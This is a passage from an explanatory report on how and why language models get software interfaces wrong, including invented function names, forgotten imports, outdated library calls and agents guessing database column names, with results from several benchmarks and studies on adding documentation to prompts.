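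Fachada and colleagues partly blame ParShift's documentation. They had found it ambiguous while writing the prompt, and after the experiment they concluded that a clearer structure and more explicit examples would probably have prevented some of the errors. They plan to improve the documentation. Two models succeeded in all six tries, which suggests that the information was there but only a strong model could find it.

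Gemma 3's six ParShift programs all ran without crashing, and each returned a list of numbers in the right format, but the numbers were wrong every time. Fachada and colleagues discovered this only because they had already written a correct solution to compare against.

The second library, pyclugen, generates artificial clustered data. The models had to write code that created such data and ran several clustering methods from scikit-learn on it. Phi-4's code crashed in one of six runs. In the runs that finished, it applied the clustering methods to the wrong points. pyclugen first places points along lines and then moves them off the lines to get the final data, and Phi-4's code used the intermediate points. Both sets consist of coordinates, so scikit-learn accepted the intermediate points and the program produced a complete table of results. CodeLlama's programs called pyclugen's main function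 without all the required arguments, although the prompt described the function.

Only 7 of the 59 crashes in this second experiment came from misuse of pyclugen itself, which makes it look much easier to use than ParShift, but this count may miss some misuse. Seven models tried to import `GaussianMixture`, a scikit-learn tool, from a module that does not contain it. Python stops at the first error, and a program normally does its imports first, so any mistakes those programs made with pyclugen further down would not have been detected.

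The 17 models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The libraries' documentation had been public since 2023, so some of the models may also have been trained on it.

### Agents that guess column names

A coding agent can open a data file and look at it instead of relying on a description. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read the records of 900 runs to find out whether agents do so. The agents ran on Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, with 30 runs per model on each of ten tasks. Several tasks required figures from a database or from CSV files, which are tables saved as plain text. A program depends on the columns of these tables just as it depends on a library's interface, but the library's documentation does not list them.

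In the simplest database task, Granite started by querying a table named `orders`, but the table was actually named `enterprise_orders`. In some runs it used successive error messages to find the right table and columns, and in others it kept guessing. It succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, although it had a tool that lists every table and column. When the task included an instruction to start with that tool, it succeeded in all 30.

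Llama 4 Maverick often made the same sort of guess with CSV files, but its errors were less visible. One task was to compute the customers' average age, and Maverick's code looked for a column called `age` when the file had `AGE_YRS`. The code either checked whether the column existed or caught the resulting error, so it did not crash and instead reported an average age of 0.0 or zero customers. Maverick then read the output, rejected it as impossible, looked at the column headings and corrected the program. Of its 22 successful runs on this task, 21 went this way.

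This kind of recovery is possible only when the result cannot be true. In another database task, with six questions, an agent might need to count the orders from one region. If the code filters for `SW` and the database uses a different label, no rows match and the query returns 0, again without an error. Roig designed the task so that 0 was sometimes correct, so an agent could tell a true zero from a false one only by checking which labels the database used. Granite got some answers wrong in this way and never checked the zeros. Maverick completed the task in 13 of 30 runs, and guessed labels were also the main cause of its failures.

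DeepSeek V3.1 checked the data much more carefully, though not consistently. In the simplest database task, it listed the region codes before using them in 27 of 30 runs, and all 30 runs succeeded. In a task with four CSV files, it looked only at the first few lines of each and failed in 10 of 30 runs because it made wrong assumptions about the values further down. For example, it took "East" to include Northeast and Southeast, which were separate regions in the data.

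An instruction helped here too. With a hint to examine the columns first and to answer 0 if a company was not in the database, DeepSeek's average on the six-question task rose from 53% to 87.5%. Most of the remaining failures involved order status values, which the hint did not mention.

When the question was about orders above an amount such as 24,734, Granite and Maverick sometimes compared this number with the order's ID instead of its value, even after both column names had appeared in their input. The query still ran because both columns contain numbers. Roig suspects that amounts that aren't round numbers are rare in training examples and look more like IDs.

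All three models are open and ran without a separate reasoning stage, so stronger current agents may guess less, but the zeros would be just as hard to spot in their output.

### A silent failure in the public goods game

The following example is constructed. Suppose a model has to write a strategy for a group of four. The strategy cooperates in the first round and goes on cooperating as long as at least two of its three opponents did so in the previous round. Once it has defected, it defects for the rest of the game. To find out whether it has already defected, it looks at its own last action:

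```python
def __call__(self, history):
    if history.round_number == 0:
        return Action.C
    still_cooperating = history.my_actions[-1] == Action.C
    if still_cooperating and history.opponent_cooperators[-1] >= 2:
        return Action.C
    return Action.D
```

Every name in this code exists, and the plan behind it is sound. The mistake is in the fourth line, which compares the last action with `Action.C`, although the game records past actions as `True` or `False`. If `Action` is an ordinary Python enumeration (a fixed set of named values), each of its values equals only itself, so `True == Action.C` is false.

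In round 1 the strategy cooperates, and the game records `True`. In round 2 the strategy defects because `True` isn't equal to `Action.C`. The game then records `False`, which isn't equal to `Action.C` either, so the strategy defects in every later round.

With a growth factor of 2 and 20 rounds, if all four players use this strategy, each earns 2 in the first round, when everyone cooperates, and 1 in each of the other 19 rounds, when nobody does. Python reports no error, but each player ends with 2 + 19 × 1 = 21 instead of the 20 × 2 = 40 that the strategy as planned would have earned.

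The comparison would be right in Axelrod, the older library for such games, where the history contains the same kind of action that a strategy returns. It would also work here if the game's author had used an enumeration whose members are integers and had given `Action.C` the value 1, because Python treats `True` as equal to 1. A reader can't tell from the strategy's code which of these is the case. The correct version, `still_cooperating = history.my_actions[-1]`, is shorter.

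The faulty strategy can even earn more than the correct one when the two play together. Suppose one player uses the faulty version and the other three use the correct one. From round 2 on, the faulty strategy defects, but the others continue to cooperate because each still has two cooperating opponents, which is enough under the correct rule. Their three contributions double to 6, so each of the four players receives 1.5. The defector also keeps the 1 it did not contribute, so it earns 2.5 per round. Over 20 rounds it earns 2 + 19 × 2.5 = 49.5, while each of the others earns 2 + 19 × 1.5 = 30.5. In a tournament that ranks strategies by earnings, the faulty program would beat the three correct ones, and anyone who looked only at the results would mistake the bug for a deliberate free-riding strategy.

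A single call with a made-up history of one round, in which all four players cooperated, exposes the mistake. The call should return `Action.C`, but the faulty strategy returns `Action.D`.

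## Missing imports, typos and how common each kind of failure is

Unlike the other failures, a slip is not caused by missing knowledge. Any current model can identify `math` as the Python module that contains the rounding-up function `ceil`, but it can still write `math.ceil` in a file that never imports `math`. More information about the interface may not prevent this, because the call itself is correct.

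### A forgotten import in the running example

Here is a constructed strategy for a group of six. It cooperates if at least half of its five opponents did so in the last round, and it rounds 2.5 up to 3:

```python
def __call__(self, history):
    cooperators = history.opponent_cooperators
    if history.round_number == 0 or cooperators[-1] == 5:
        return Action.C
    threshold = math.ceil(5 / 2)
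    return Action.C if cooperators[-1] >= threshold else Action.D
```

The file has no `import math`. If a tester runs six copies of this strategy against each other, every copy cooperates in every round. The function always returns before it reaches `math`, so the test passes. Against a single defector, the function crashes in the second round with a `NameError`.

Many missing imports seem to be slips of this sort, judging by the contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues collected. With the ordinary prompt, missing imports made up 56.6% of the compilation errors in C++, 35.5% in C, 20.5% in Rust and 8.1% in Java. The researchers attribute the differences to the languages' design, since C and C++ need an import line (an "include") for nearly everything, even printing, while Java and Rust load the basics automatically. So the models forgot import lines most often in the languages that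 require the most of them. Missing imports also became much less common when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before writing the code, although this gave the model no new information about any library.

Models differ a lot in how often they leave out imports. In C++, Gemini-2.0-Flash left out a needed import 532 times, GPT-4.1-mini 198 times and the newer GPT-oss:120b once. Nogueira and colleagues suspect that training data is part of the cause, for example solutions from the practice site LeetCode that lack include lines.

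Not every missing import is a slip, though. Majdoub and colleagues checked 100 Python files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written for LangChain and similar fast-changing frameworks. They found 228 import errors in 84 of the files:

| Import error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real class or function, wrong path | 93 | 40.8% |
| Missing import | 79 | 34.6% |
| Library, module or class that does not exist | 28 | 12.3% |
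| Outdated import | 17 | 7.5% |
| Unused import (harmless) | 11 | 4.8% |

The wrong paths and the nonexistent items both count as invented names here, and together they account for just over half of the errors. The 79 missing imports are harder to interpret. When a model uses parts of the framework AutoGen without importing it, the model may have left out a line it could have written correctly, or it may have been unable to write the correct line. Majdoub and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for frameworks that change as often as AutoGen does. Asking the model separately for the import line would distinguish the two.

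### Why one bad import can stop a whole file

Python loads a file by running it from top to bottom. When it reaches a function definition, it stores the function without running the code inside, so the missing `math` import can go unnoticed until the code that uses it runs. Import lines at the top of the file run immediately, so a wrong import fails at once and the rest of the file doesn't load.

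Suppose a file of 30 strategies starts with `import maths` instead of `import math`, and only one strategy uses the module. Python stops at that line and defines none of the 30. The tournament program loading the file stops too, unless it catches the error. A syntax error anywhere in the file has the same effect, because Python checks the syntax before it runs the first line. A missing import also has this effect if the name is used outside a function body, as in `class Grudger(Strategy):`, because Python needs `Strategy` while it loads the file.

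For *HeuriGym* (2025), researchers at Cornell, Harvard and NVIDIA had nine models write Python programs for nine optimization problems, such as planning airline crews' trips. The models dated from late 2024 to mid-2025. Each had up to ten attempts per problem and was given the error messages from its earlier attempts. The prompt listed the available libraries with their version numbers.

Gemini 2.5 Flash nevertheless wrote a program that imported `ortools`, a real optimization library that was not installed on the test machine. The list in its prompt covered this point, so a lack of information does not explain the error. The researchers conclude that the model did not strictly follow its instructions.

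In another case, o4-mini's program called `random()` when `random` was the name of the whole module, so it stopped with the error that a "module" is not callable. Python programmers can write `import random` and then `random.random()`, or `from random import random` and then `random()`. The program combined the first import with the second call. The researchers attribute this to a misunderstanding of the interface, but a slip seems more likely because the module is so common. The error was also easy to miss in a test, because the faulty line was `if len(ci) > 1 and random() < 0.1`, and Python evaluates the second condition only if the first is true.

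Error messages helped the models fix most crashes. On the first attempt, o4-mini's programs ran on all the test inputs, DeepSeek-V3's on 91%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 51% and Llama 4 Maverick's on 13%. The failures included trouble with reading or writing files, so not all of them were slips. Within five attempts, seven of the nine models had reached 100%. The rates moved in large jumps because a single program handles all the inputs for a problem. On one scheduling problem, Claude's first program ran on none of the inputs and a later one ran on all of them. Valid solutions were much harder to get. Even after ten attempts, the best model, o4-mini, had them for only 74.8% of the inputs.

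### Board games with and without a prescribed interface

A prescribed interface gives a model more to get wrong, but it can also leave less code to write. In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) compared programs written with and without such an interface. They chose 12 board games, half well known and half obscure, and disguised them so that the models would not just recall existing programs. For example, tic-tac-toe became "Peridot", played with A and V.

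Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o each programmed every game in three ways: freely from the rules, with the Boardwalk interface and its documentation in the prompt, and by adapting their own free version to the interface. Boardwalk displays the board and runs the turns, while the program must supply four methods, including `validate_move`, which decides whether a move is legal, and `next_player`. The researchers played the games by hand and recorded which of seven types of error each program had, counting each type at most once per program.

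| Model | Errors, free | Errors, with interface | Errors, adapted | Error-free games, free | Error-free games, with interface | Error-free games, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 | 18 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 15 | 24 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Requiring the interface raised the number of errors for Claude and DeepSeek but not for GPT-4o. Misuse of the interface, which is possible only when one is required, explains little of the increase. It accounts for one of Claude's 16 errors and none of DeepSeek's 18. Most of the additional errors were in the rules of the game. The number of programs that ended the game wrongly or named the wrong winner rose from one to five for Claude, and the number that misjudged which moves were legal rose from one to six for DeepSeek. Dividing the rules among prescribed methods may have made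 them harder to implement, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The result for Claude is the most reliable, because all its games were playable. Five of DeepSeek's free programs were unplayable, compared with two of the programs it wrote with the interface. Nobody can find mistakes in the rules of a game that doesn't run, so DeepSeek's count of 11 is probably too low. GPT-4o's difference of one is meaningless, because each model wrote only one program per game and method.

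The pattern was different for ordinary programming errors, which kept 6 of the 36 free programs from running, 11 of the 36 adapted ones and none of the 36 written directly for the interface. A likely reason the last group had none is that Boardwalk provides much of the code in which a model could otherwise make mistakes.

Many of the adapted programs still called methods that existed only in the free version, such as `_check_game_over` where Boardwalk has `game_finished`. The definition used here counts this as an invented name, but it looks more like a slip, because the prompt contained both the old program and the new documentation and the model failed to replace one name with the other. Other programs lacked `next_player`, the only one of the four required methods that the models ever left out.

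### How often each kind of failure occurs

Three studies sorted large numbers of faulty programs by hand. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, used short, self-contained problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, took functions from real projects and had models rewrite them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, used both kinds of task, and the current version of their study includes the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The percentages are shares of the mistakes each group counted, not of all programs:

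| Study | Models | Tasks | Categories closest to interface failures | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 (January 2024 version), Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2,268 self-contained problems in Python and Java | API misuse 10.80%; mishandled return values 1.10% | Wrong or missing conditions 29.89% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo and five open models with at most 7 billion weights | 230 functions from Python projects | API knowledge 20.41%; undefined or unimported names 11.26%; library knowledge 2.68%; environment 0.94% | Conflicts with the task's requirements 43.53% |
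| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 (January 2024 version), DeepSeek-R1, CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 7B | 164 self-contained problems in Python; 460 functions from Python and Java projects | Library or project knowledge 25.99%; undefined variables 16.91% | Behaviour that contradicts the task 35.40% |

Chen and colleagues and Zhang, Wang and colleagues both found more mistakes in handling the task itself than in using an interface. Liu and colleagues found similar shares of the two. Hallucinations involving library or project knowledge and undefined variables together make up 42.9% of their total, and conflicts with the task's requirements make up 39.6%, though some undefined variables probably have nothing to do with an interface. Across the studies, the share of mistakes involving an interface ranges from about a tenth to more than two fifths, and much of that difference comes from the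 tasks. Liu and colleagues tested the same five models on different kinds of task and found 21 hallucinations per 100 programs for self-contained problems, 39 for functions from Python projects and 51 for functions from Java projects. A self-contained problem needs little beyond the language's own functions, while a function in a project often calls other parts of that project, which the prompts did not describe, so the models had to guess.

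The categories also have different boundaries. For Chen and colleagues, API misuse means choosing the wrong function or giving the right one wrong arguments. In one of their examples, the code calls `round` for a problem that always requires rounding up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' API category also includes outdated functions, poor error handling and nonexistent parameters, such as `year` in `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`. Their category of undefined or unimported names includes both slips and invented names. For example, one model called `generate_default_schema()` in a project whose function is `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`.

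None of the three studies measures slips such as typos and missing imports well. Chen and colleagues discarded programs that did not compile, to focus on subtler mistakes. There were only 27, or about 0.6% if each of the two models contributed one program per problem, so typos that break the syntax were evidently rare even for these models. But a Python file with a missing import still compiles, so the 27 do not include forgotten imports in Python. Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes syntax errors and faulty reasoning. Of their 3,120 programs, 899 contained an error but no hallucination, and the shares do not include those errors.

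The share of a model's errors that involve interfaces can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a model makes 60 logic errors and 20 interface errors, so 25% of its errors involve interfaces. If its successor makes 20 of each, that share doubles to 50%, although the number of interface errors hasn't changed. Something similar may have happened with DeepSeek-R1. It had the fewest hallucinations of the five models in Liu and colleagues' study, but the largest share of them concerned libraries and projects.

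### What the counts leave open about current models

The newest model in the three studies is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, so their percentages don't show how often current models fail or how common each kind of failure is now. Stronger models have probably reduced some kinds of mistake more than others, so the current shares can't be calculated from the old ones.

GPT-oss:120b left out only one import in C++, which suggests that a recent model can almost eliminate this error on contest problems. The picture seems worse for work inside existing projects. *No More Import Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 made import errors in 18 of 103 tasks (17.5%) that required it to write tests for Java code, and cites a study of eight coding agents in which import errors were the most frequent kind of error. The difficulty in the Java tasks was using only imports available in the project, so these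 errors are probably closer to invented names than to forgotten lines. The C++ and Java results come from different models and tasks, so they do not show which kind of failure is now more common overall.

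## Why models get interfaces wrong

A model can get an interface wrong because it has seen little code that uses it, because a wrong name fits the library's usual pattern, because what it learned is out of date, or because its training rewarded guessing. These causes often work together. For instance, a model that has seen few examples of a function has to guess its name from the library's usual pattern.

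### Rarely used functions

Training usually minimizes the average error over all examples. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) explains that this favours common functions, such as Java's `List.add`, over the many functions that each appear in only a few programs.

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, by Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, measures this effect most directly. Its benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks, each needing one function from the libraries of Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, two cloud computing services. The prompt contains the import lines, the variables and a comment describing what the next call should do, and ends just before the call.

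To estimate how often models had seen each function in training, the researchers counted occurrences of its name in the relevant files of The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of code. Functions with up to 10 occurrences count as rare, those with 11 to 100 as medium, and those with more than 100 as common. The published percentages imply 267 rare, 150 medium and 205 common tasks. Each band includes both simple and complicated functions, so complexity alone should not explain a difference between the bands.

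A call is valid if it uses the right function with arguments that fit the signature. The researchers checked this with a dummy function that had the same parameters as the real one. Their test therefore catches invented names and many wrong calls, but a value in the wrong format would pass. They tested twelve models, including these six:

| Model | Valid calls, common functions | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
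| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.80% | 69.33% | 32.21% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02% | 22.67% | 5.24% |

General programming skill helped little with rare functions. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, GPT-4o scored 90.2% and DeepSeekCoder-33B scored 52.5%, but their scores on rare functions were less than four points apart. GPT-4o used a name that does not exist in 53% of its failures on rare functions, called the right function with wrong arguments in 34%, and called a real function that was the wrong one in 13%.

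Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each function appears in GPT-4o's training data, so The Stack v2 is only a stand-in for that data. Many rare functions are also new, which makes it hard to separate the effects of rarity and age.

### Documentation for rare and common functions

Jain and colleagues then gave the models documentation. A model first wrote a call, a search program used that call to look for a matching page, and the model tried again with a summary of the page in its prompt. The researchers set the search to find the right page only half the time, to imitate an imperfect search tool. GPT-4o's valid calls changed as follows:

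| Documentation | Common | Medium | Rare | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Every time | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Only when needed | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

When GPT-4o received documentation for every task, its score rose 9 points on rare functions but fell 39 points on common ones. Jain and colleagues attribute the drop to irrelevant pages. Assuming the right pages did no harm, GPT-4o made valid calls in at most about 16% of the common tasks for which it received a wrong page, even though it could call nearly all of these functions without documentation. For StarCoder2-3B, a small model, documentation hurt performance on common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time.

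The remedy was to consult the documentation only if the function's name in the first attempt was missing from a list of real functions, or if the model had given any token of the name a probability below 0.8. Under this rule, GPT-4o needed documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. It did better on rare functions this way than when it consulted documentation every time, presumably because wrong pages no longer spoiled calls that were already right.

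The content of the page also mattered a lot. In a separate test, StarCoder2-3B always received the right page. The share of its calls that were valid rose from 42% to 53% when the page gave only the function's name, and to 87% when it also listed the required and optional arguments. The full documentation raised the share to 89% but used 13 times as many tokens as the name and argument list.

### A newer measurement

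GPT-4o is long out of date. The closest thing to a newer measurement comes from Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, although they sorted functions by whether they had changed between versions, and not by how often programmers use them. They tested thirteen models on 29 versions of three popular scientific libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls, name functions from descriptions and recall signatures, without tools or a separate reasoning stage. Their average scores, out of 100, include these:

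| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

The models did worse on changed functions the newer the release was, while their scores on unchanged functions stayed level. This happened even with GPT-5.5, whose training data runs to December 2025, later than any version in the test. Cipollone and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to the models having seen fewer examples of the newest releases, because programmers had written less code for those releases by the time of training. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not count training examples to confirm it.

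Reasoning did not close the gap, because a model can't deduce what a library's developers happened to decide. With reasoning, GPT-5.1's scores on PyTorch rose, but its disadvantage on changed functions still grew from 5 points in the oldest release to 22 in the newest. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disadvantage grew from 5 points to 11.

These three libraries are among the most widely used in Python. By contrast, no public code uses a company's private library, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* lists private interfaces as a case where models are more likely to hallucinate. The `history` object in the public goods game was a similar case before it was published.

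### Names that follow a pattern

A model may lack the right name for a function because the function is rare, but the wrong name looks convincing because it follows the conventions library authors use. Many AWS functions, for example, are named with a verb followed by the thing it acts on, as in `get_item` and `delete_message`. A model that has learned this pattern can sometimes produce the correct name of a function it has hardly seen, but the pattern also makes the nonexistent `fetch_item` look likely.

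The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust packages, called crates, that models had invented. More than half of the invented names belonged to real modules, which are parts of a crate or of Rust's standard library. The study suggests that models carry over a habit from Python, where importing a module looks much like importing a package. Rust separates the two more strictly. However, some of these cases may be slips, such as code that uses `HashMap` without the line that imports it from the standard library.

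Majdoub and colleagues found the line `from openai import OpenAIGym` in generated code. OpenAI published a toolkit called Gym, but the `openai` library has no `OpenAIGym` class. The invented name joins two real names in the usual style for classes. The output of all five of Churilov's models included the same 104 invented package names, which also suggests that models follow common naming patterns, though the same false names may instead have been in their training data.

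An invented name can also affect the code after it. Jain and colleagues took 171 real programs that use AWS, replaced a function's name with an invented one, and had three StarCoder2 models continue the code. The continuations scored 2 to 4 points lower out of 100 on similarity to the original code than when the name was correct. The effect is small, but it means correcting the name alone may not repair the program.

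### Training data that is out of date

Libraries change after a model's training ends, and the training data mixes code from many years. For example, PyTorch replaced `torch.gels`, its function for solving least-squares problems, with `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. A model's training data may well include all three.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, studied 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement in eight Python libraries. They collected 28,125 pieces of code from GitHub that used one or the other, cut each off just before the line that used the function, and had seven models write that line. The models were GPT-3.5 and six open models with at most 7 billion weights: CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder2-3B, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and three sizes of CodeGen.

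Depending on the model, 9% to 23% of completions used either a deprecated function or its replacement. In the rest, the models wrote some other call. Of the completions that used one of the two, 25% to 38% used the deprecated function, which is about 3% to 8% of all completions.

The surrounding code made far more difference than the choice of model. Among completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement, the models used the deprecated one in 70% to 90% of cases where the human programmer had done so, but in only 9% to 18% where the programmer had used the replacement. The variable names and other calls in the file apparently influenced which function the models used. The overall rate of deprecated use, 25% to 38%, therefore depends partly on the sample, which had about twice as many up-to-date pieces of code as outdated ones.

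The models used deprecated functions in 50% to 70% of the relevant completions for PyTorch, but generally in about 20% or less for NumPy and scikit-learn. Wang and colleagues point out that PyTorch moved many functions to a new module without changing how programmers use them. The code around `torch.lstsq` therefore looks the same as the code around `torch.linalg.lstsq`, and doesn't indicate which function is current.

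The researchers also tried two repairs. The first replaced the deprecated name during generation and let the model write the rest of the call again, which fixed more than 85% of the cases with the open models. The second added a line to the prompt telling the model to use the replacement, but they judged that this did not work well enough.

These completions are not necessarily failures, since deprecated functions still work. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) criticizes this study and similar ones for not running the generated code with a particular version of the library. The percentages therefore measure how often older models repeated old usage, but not how many programs would have crashed.

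Newer models rarely use a function from the wrong version of a library. In the tests by Cipollone and colleagues, such functions made up about 1% or less of GPT-5.5's answers. They get parameters wrong more often. When GPT-5.5 had to recall the complete signature of a function whose parameters had changed, 4% to 6% of the parameters it listed belonged to a different version, depending on the library. For GPT-4.1, the range was 7% to 12%. Another 6% to 16% of GPT-5.5's parameters were not in any version's signature, though some of these may be valid, because a Python function can accept parameters that its signature does not name.

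Stating the version number barely helped in these tests. For PyTorch functions that had changed, it raised the share of correct calls by 2 to 3 percentage points with reasoning switched on, and by less without reasoning.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

None of this explains why a model writes a name when it doesn't know the right one. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

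The first half of their explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and asks which are which. A language model can take this test because it gives every statement a probability. Statements above a certain threshold count as valid and the others as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a relationship between this test and the text a model generates:

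*share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of wrong answers on the test − (number of valid answers ÷ number of possible errors) − miscalibration*

Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies in the training text, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. Suppose a model gets 10% of the test wrong. A birthday question has 364 possible wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". If miscalibration is close to zero, the model must then get at least 20% − 0.5%, or a little over 19%, of its answers wrong, even if its training data is perfect.

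Facts without any pattern are the hardest to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items occurring only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will not be in the sample.

Some parts of an interface are arbitrary, like birthdays. Nobody can deduce from general principles whether a library stores a price under the key `price` or `unit_cost`. Function names are more regular, so the result for patternless facts does not strictly apply to them, but it is consistent with the high failure rates on rare functions in CloudAPIBench.

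The second half of the explanation is that later training, and the tests developers use to judge their models, reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined use this scoring. One is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and succeeds only if its repair passes the tests. A model gets no points on SWE-bench for asking what a method is called, but it might pass by guessing the name.

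The 2025 paper proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model gains on average by answering only when it is more than 90% sure. At 80%, it would lose an average of one point per answer. The paper contains no experiment in which this scoring reduced invented names in code.

The ability to search does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing. Models may also not search at all. When Cipollone and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 4.6 web search on 16,444 PyTorch tasks, the model never used it. This may reflect a habit of guessing or misplaced confidence, since without a sign that a function has changed, a model has no reason to look it up. Invalid calls can sometimes be predicted, however. On CloudAPIBench, the probabilities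 that GPT-4o and four other models assigned to function names were a good guide to whether their calls were valid.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that scoring rewards guessing, but argues that basic limits on what models can do, together with flawed data, guarantee some false answers under any scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must give false answers to some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, says false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

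These positions are compatible. A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure produces no false statements, but it leaves questions unanswered. This only partly helps a programmer, because code with a missing method name does not run either, and someone, or the model itself, still has to find the name.

### The case for stating the interface

If a model lacks a name or remembers an old one, a prompt that contains the right name should remove the need to guess. The argument has three premises:

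1. The errors come from missing knowledge.
2. The prompt supplies that knowledge.
3. The model uses what the prompt supplies.

Stating the interface would end interface errors if every error came from missing knowledge, the prompt always supplied that knowledge, and the model always used it. The benefit shrinks quickly if these conditions hold only most of the time. For example, if 80% of the errors come from missing knowledge, the prompt supplies it in 90% of those cases, and the model uses it in 90% of the cases where it is supplied, stating the interface prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the errors.

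Giving StarCoder2-3B the function's name and list of arguments more than doubled its valid calls, which is good evidence that missing knowledge causes many errors. But missing knowledge does not explain slips such as a forgotten `import math`, because the model already knows the module.

The second premise is that the documentation contains what the model needs. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) describes many official documents as obsolete and incomplete, and even very popular libraries have gaps in theirs. `torch.Size`, the type PyTorch uses for the dimensions of its data, was part of the public interface from the earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that it did not appear in the official documentation until version 2.4, in July 2024. A prompt containing the complete official documentation of an earlier version would therefore not have included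 it.

The third premise fails if training overrides the prompt. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the prompt describes an interface differently from how the model learned it. Habits learned from Axelrod programs could cause the faulty comparison of `True` with `Action.C` in the public goods game by outweighing a correct description in the prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* measures how often models fail to follow the documentation in such conflicts.

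A model can also follow the prompt over what it learned in training when it should not. GPT-4o, for example, got calls to common functions wrong when the search returned the wrong pages. A model that always followed its prompt would make this mistake every time that happened.

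## Giving the model the documentation

Functions that have changed since a model was trained are a good test of whether it follows the documentation in its prompt, because the documentation differs from what the model learned in training.

### An experiment with 270 interface changes

*When LLMs Lag Behind*, from April 2026, describes such a test with 270 changes in eight Python libraries, including 118 in SciPy, 44 in NumPy and 35 in scikit-learn. All the changes appeared in versions released after December 2023. GPT-5 mini extracted them from the release notes, and two researchers checked every one. They discarded changes with incomplete or ambiguous documentation, so the models had better documentation than many programmers do.

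The changes are of three kinds:

- 45 replaced functions, which the library has removed or deprecated in favour of another function. For example, SciPy removed `scipy.histogram` and tells programmers to use `numpy.histogram`.
- 128 changed functions, which have a different name, different parameters or a different return type than before.
- 97 new functions.

The researchers chose eleven models whose training data, as far as they could tell, ended before December 2023. These were three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (small models that reason before they answer) and GPT-4o mini. For each change, a model had to write a short, complete program that demonstrated the new usage. One prompt contained only a short description of the change, such as the sentence about `numpy.histogram`. Another also contained the function's documentation, with its signature,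 parameters, return values, notes and usage examples.

The study's adoption rate is the share of programs that make at least some use of the change, even if they call the recommended replacement with the wrong arguments. GPT-5 mini classified programs as adopting or not by reading their code, and its labels matched those of human judges on 91.4% of 1,000 programs. The executable rate is the share of adopting programs that run without error on the library version that introduced the change. It excludes programs that ignore the change because they may still run by using some other function.

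### What the documentation added

Adding the documentation raised the average adoption rate from 74.64% to 92.87% and the average executable rate from 42.55% to 66.36%. The averages for the eleven models, worked out from the paper's tables, differ by kind of change:

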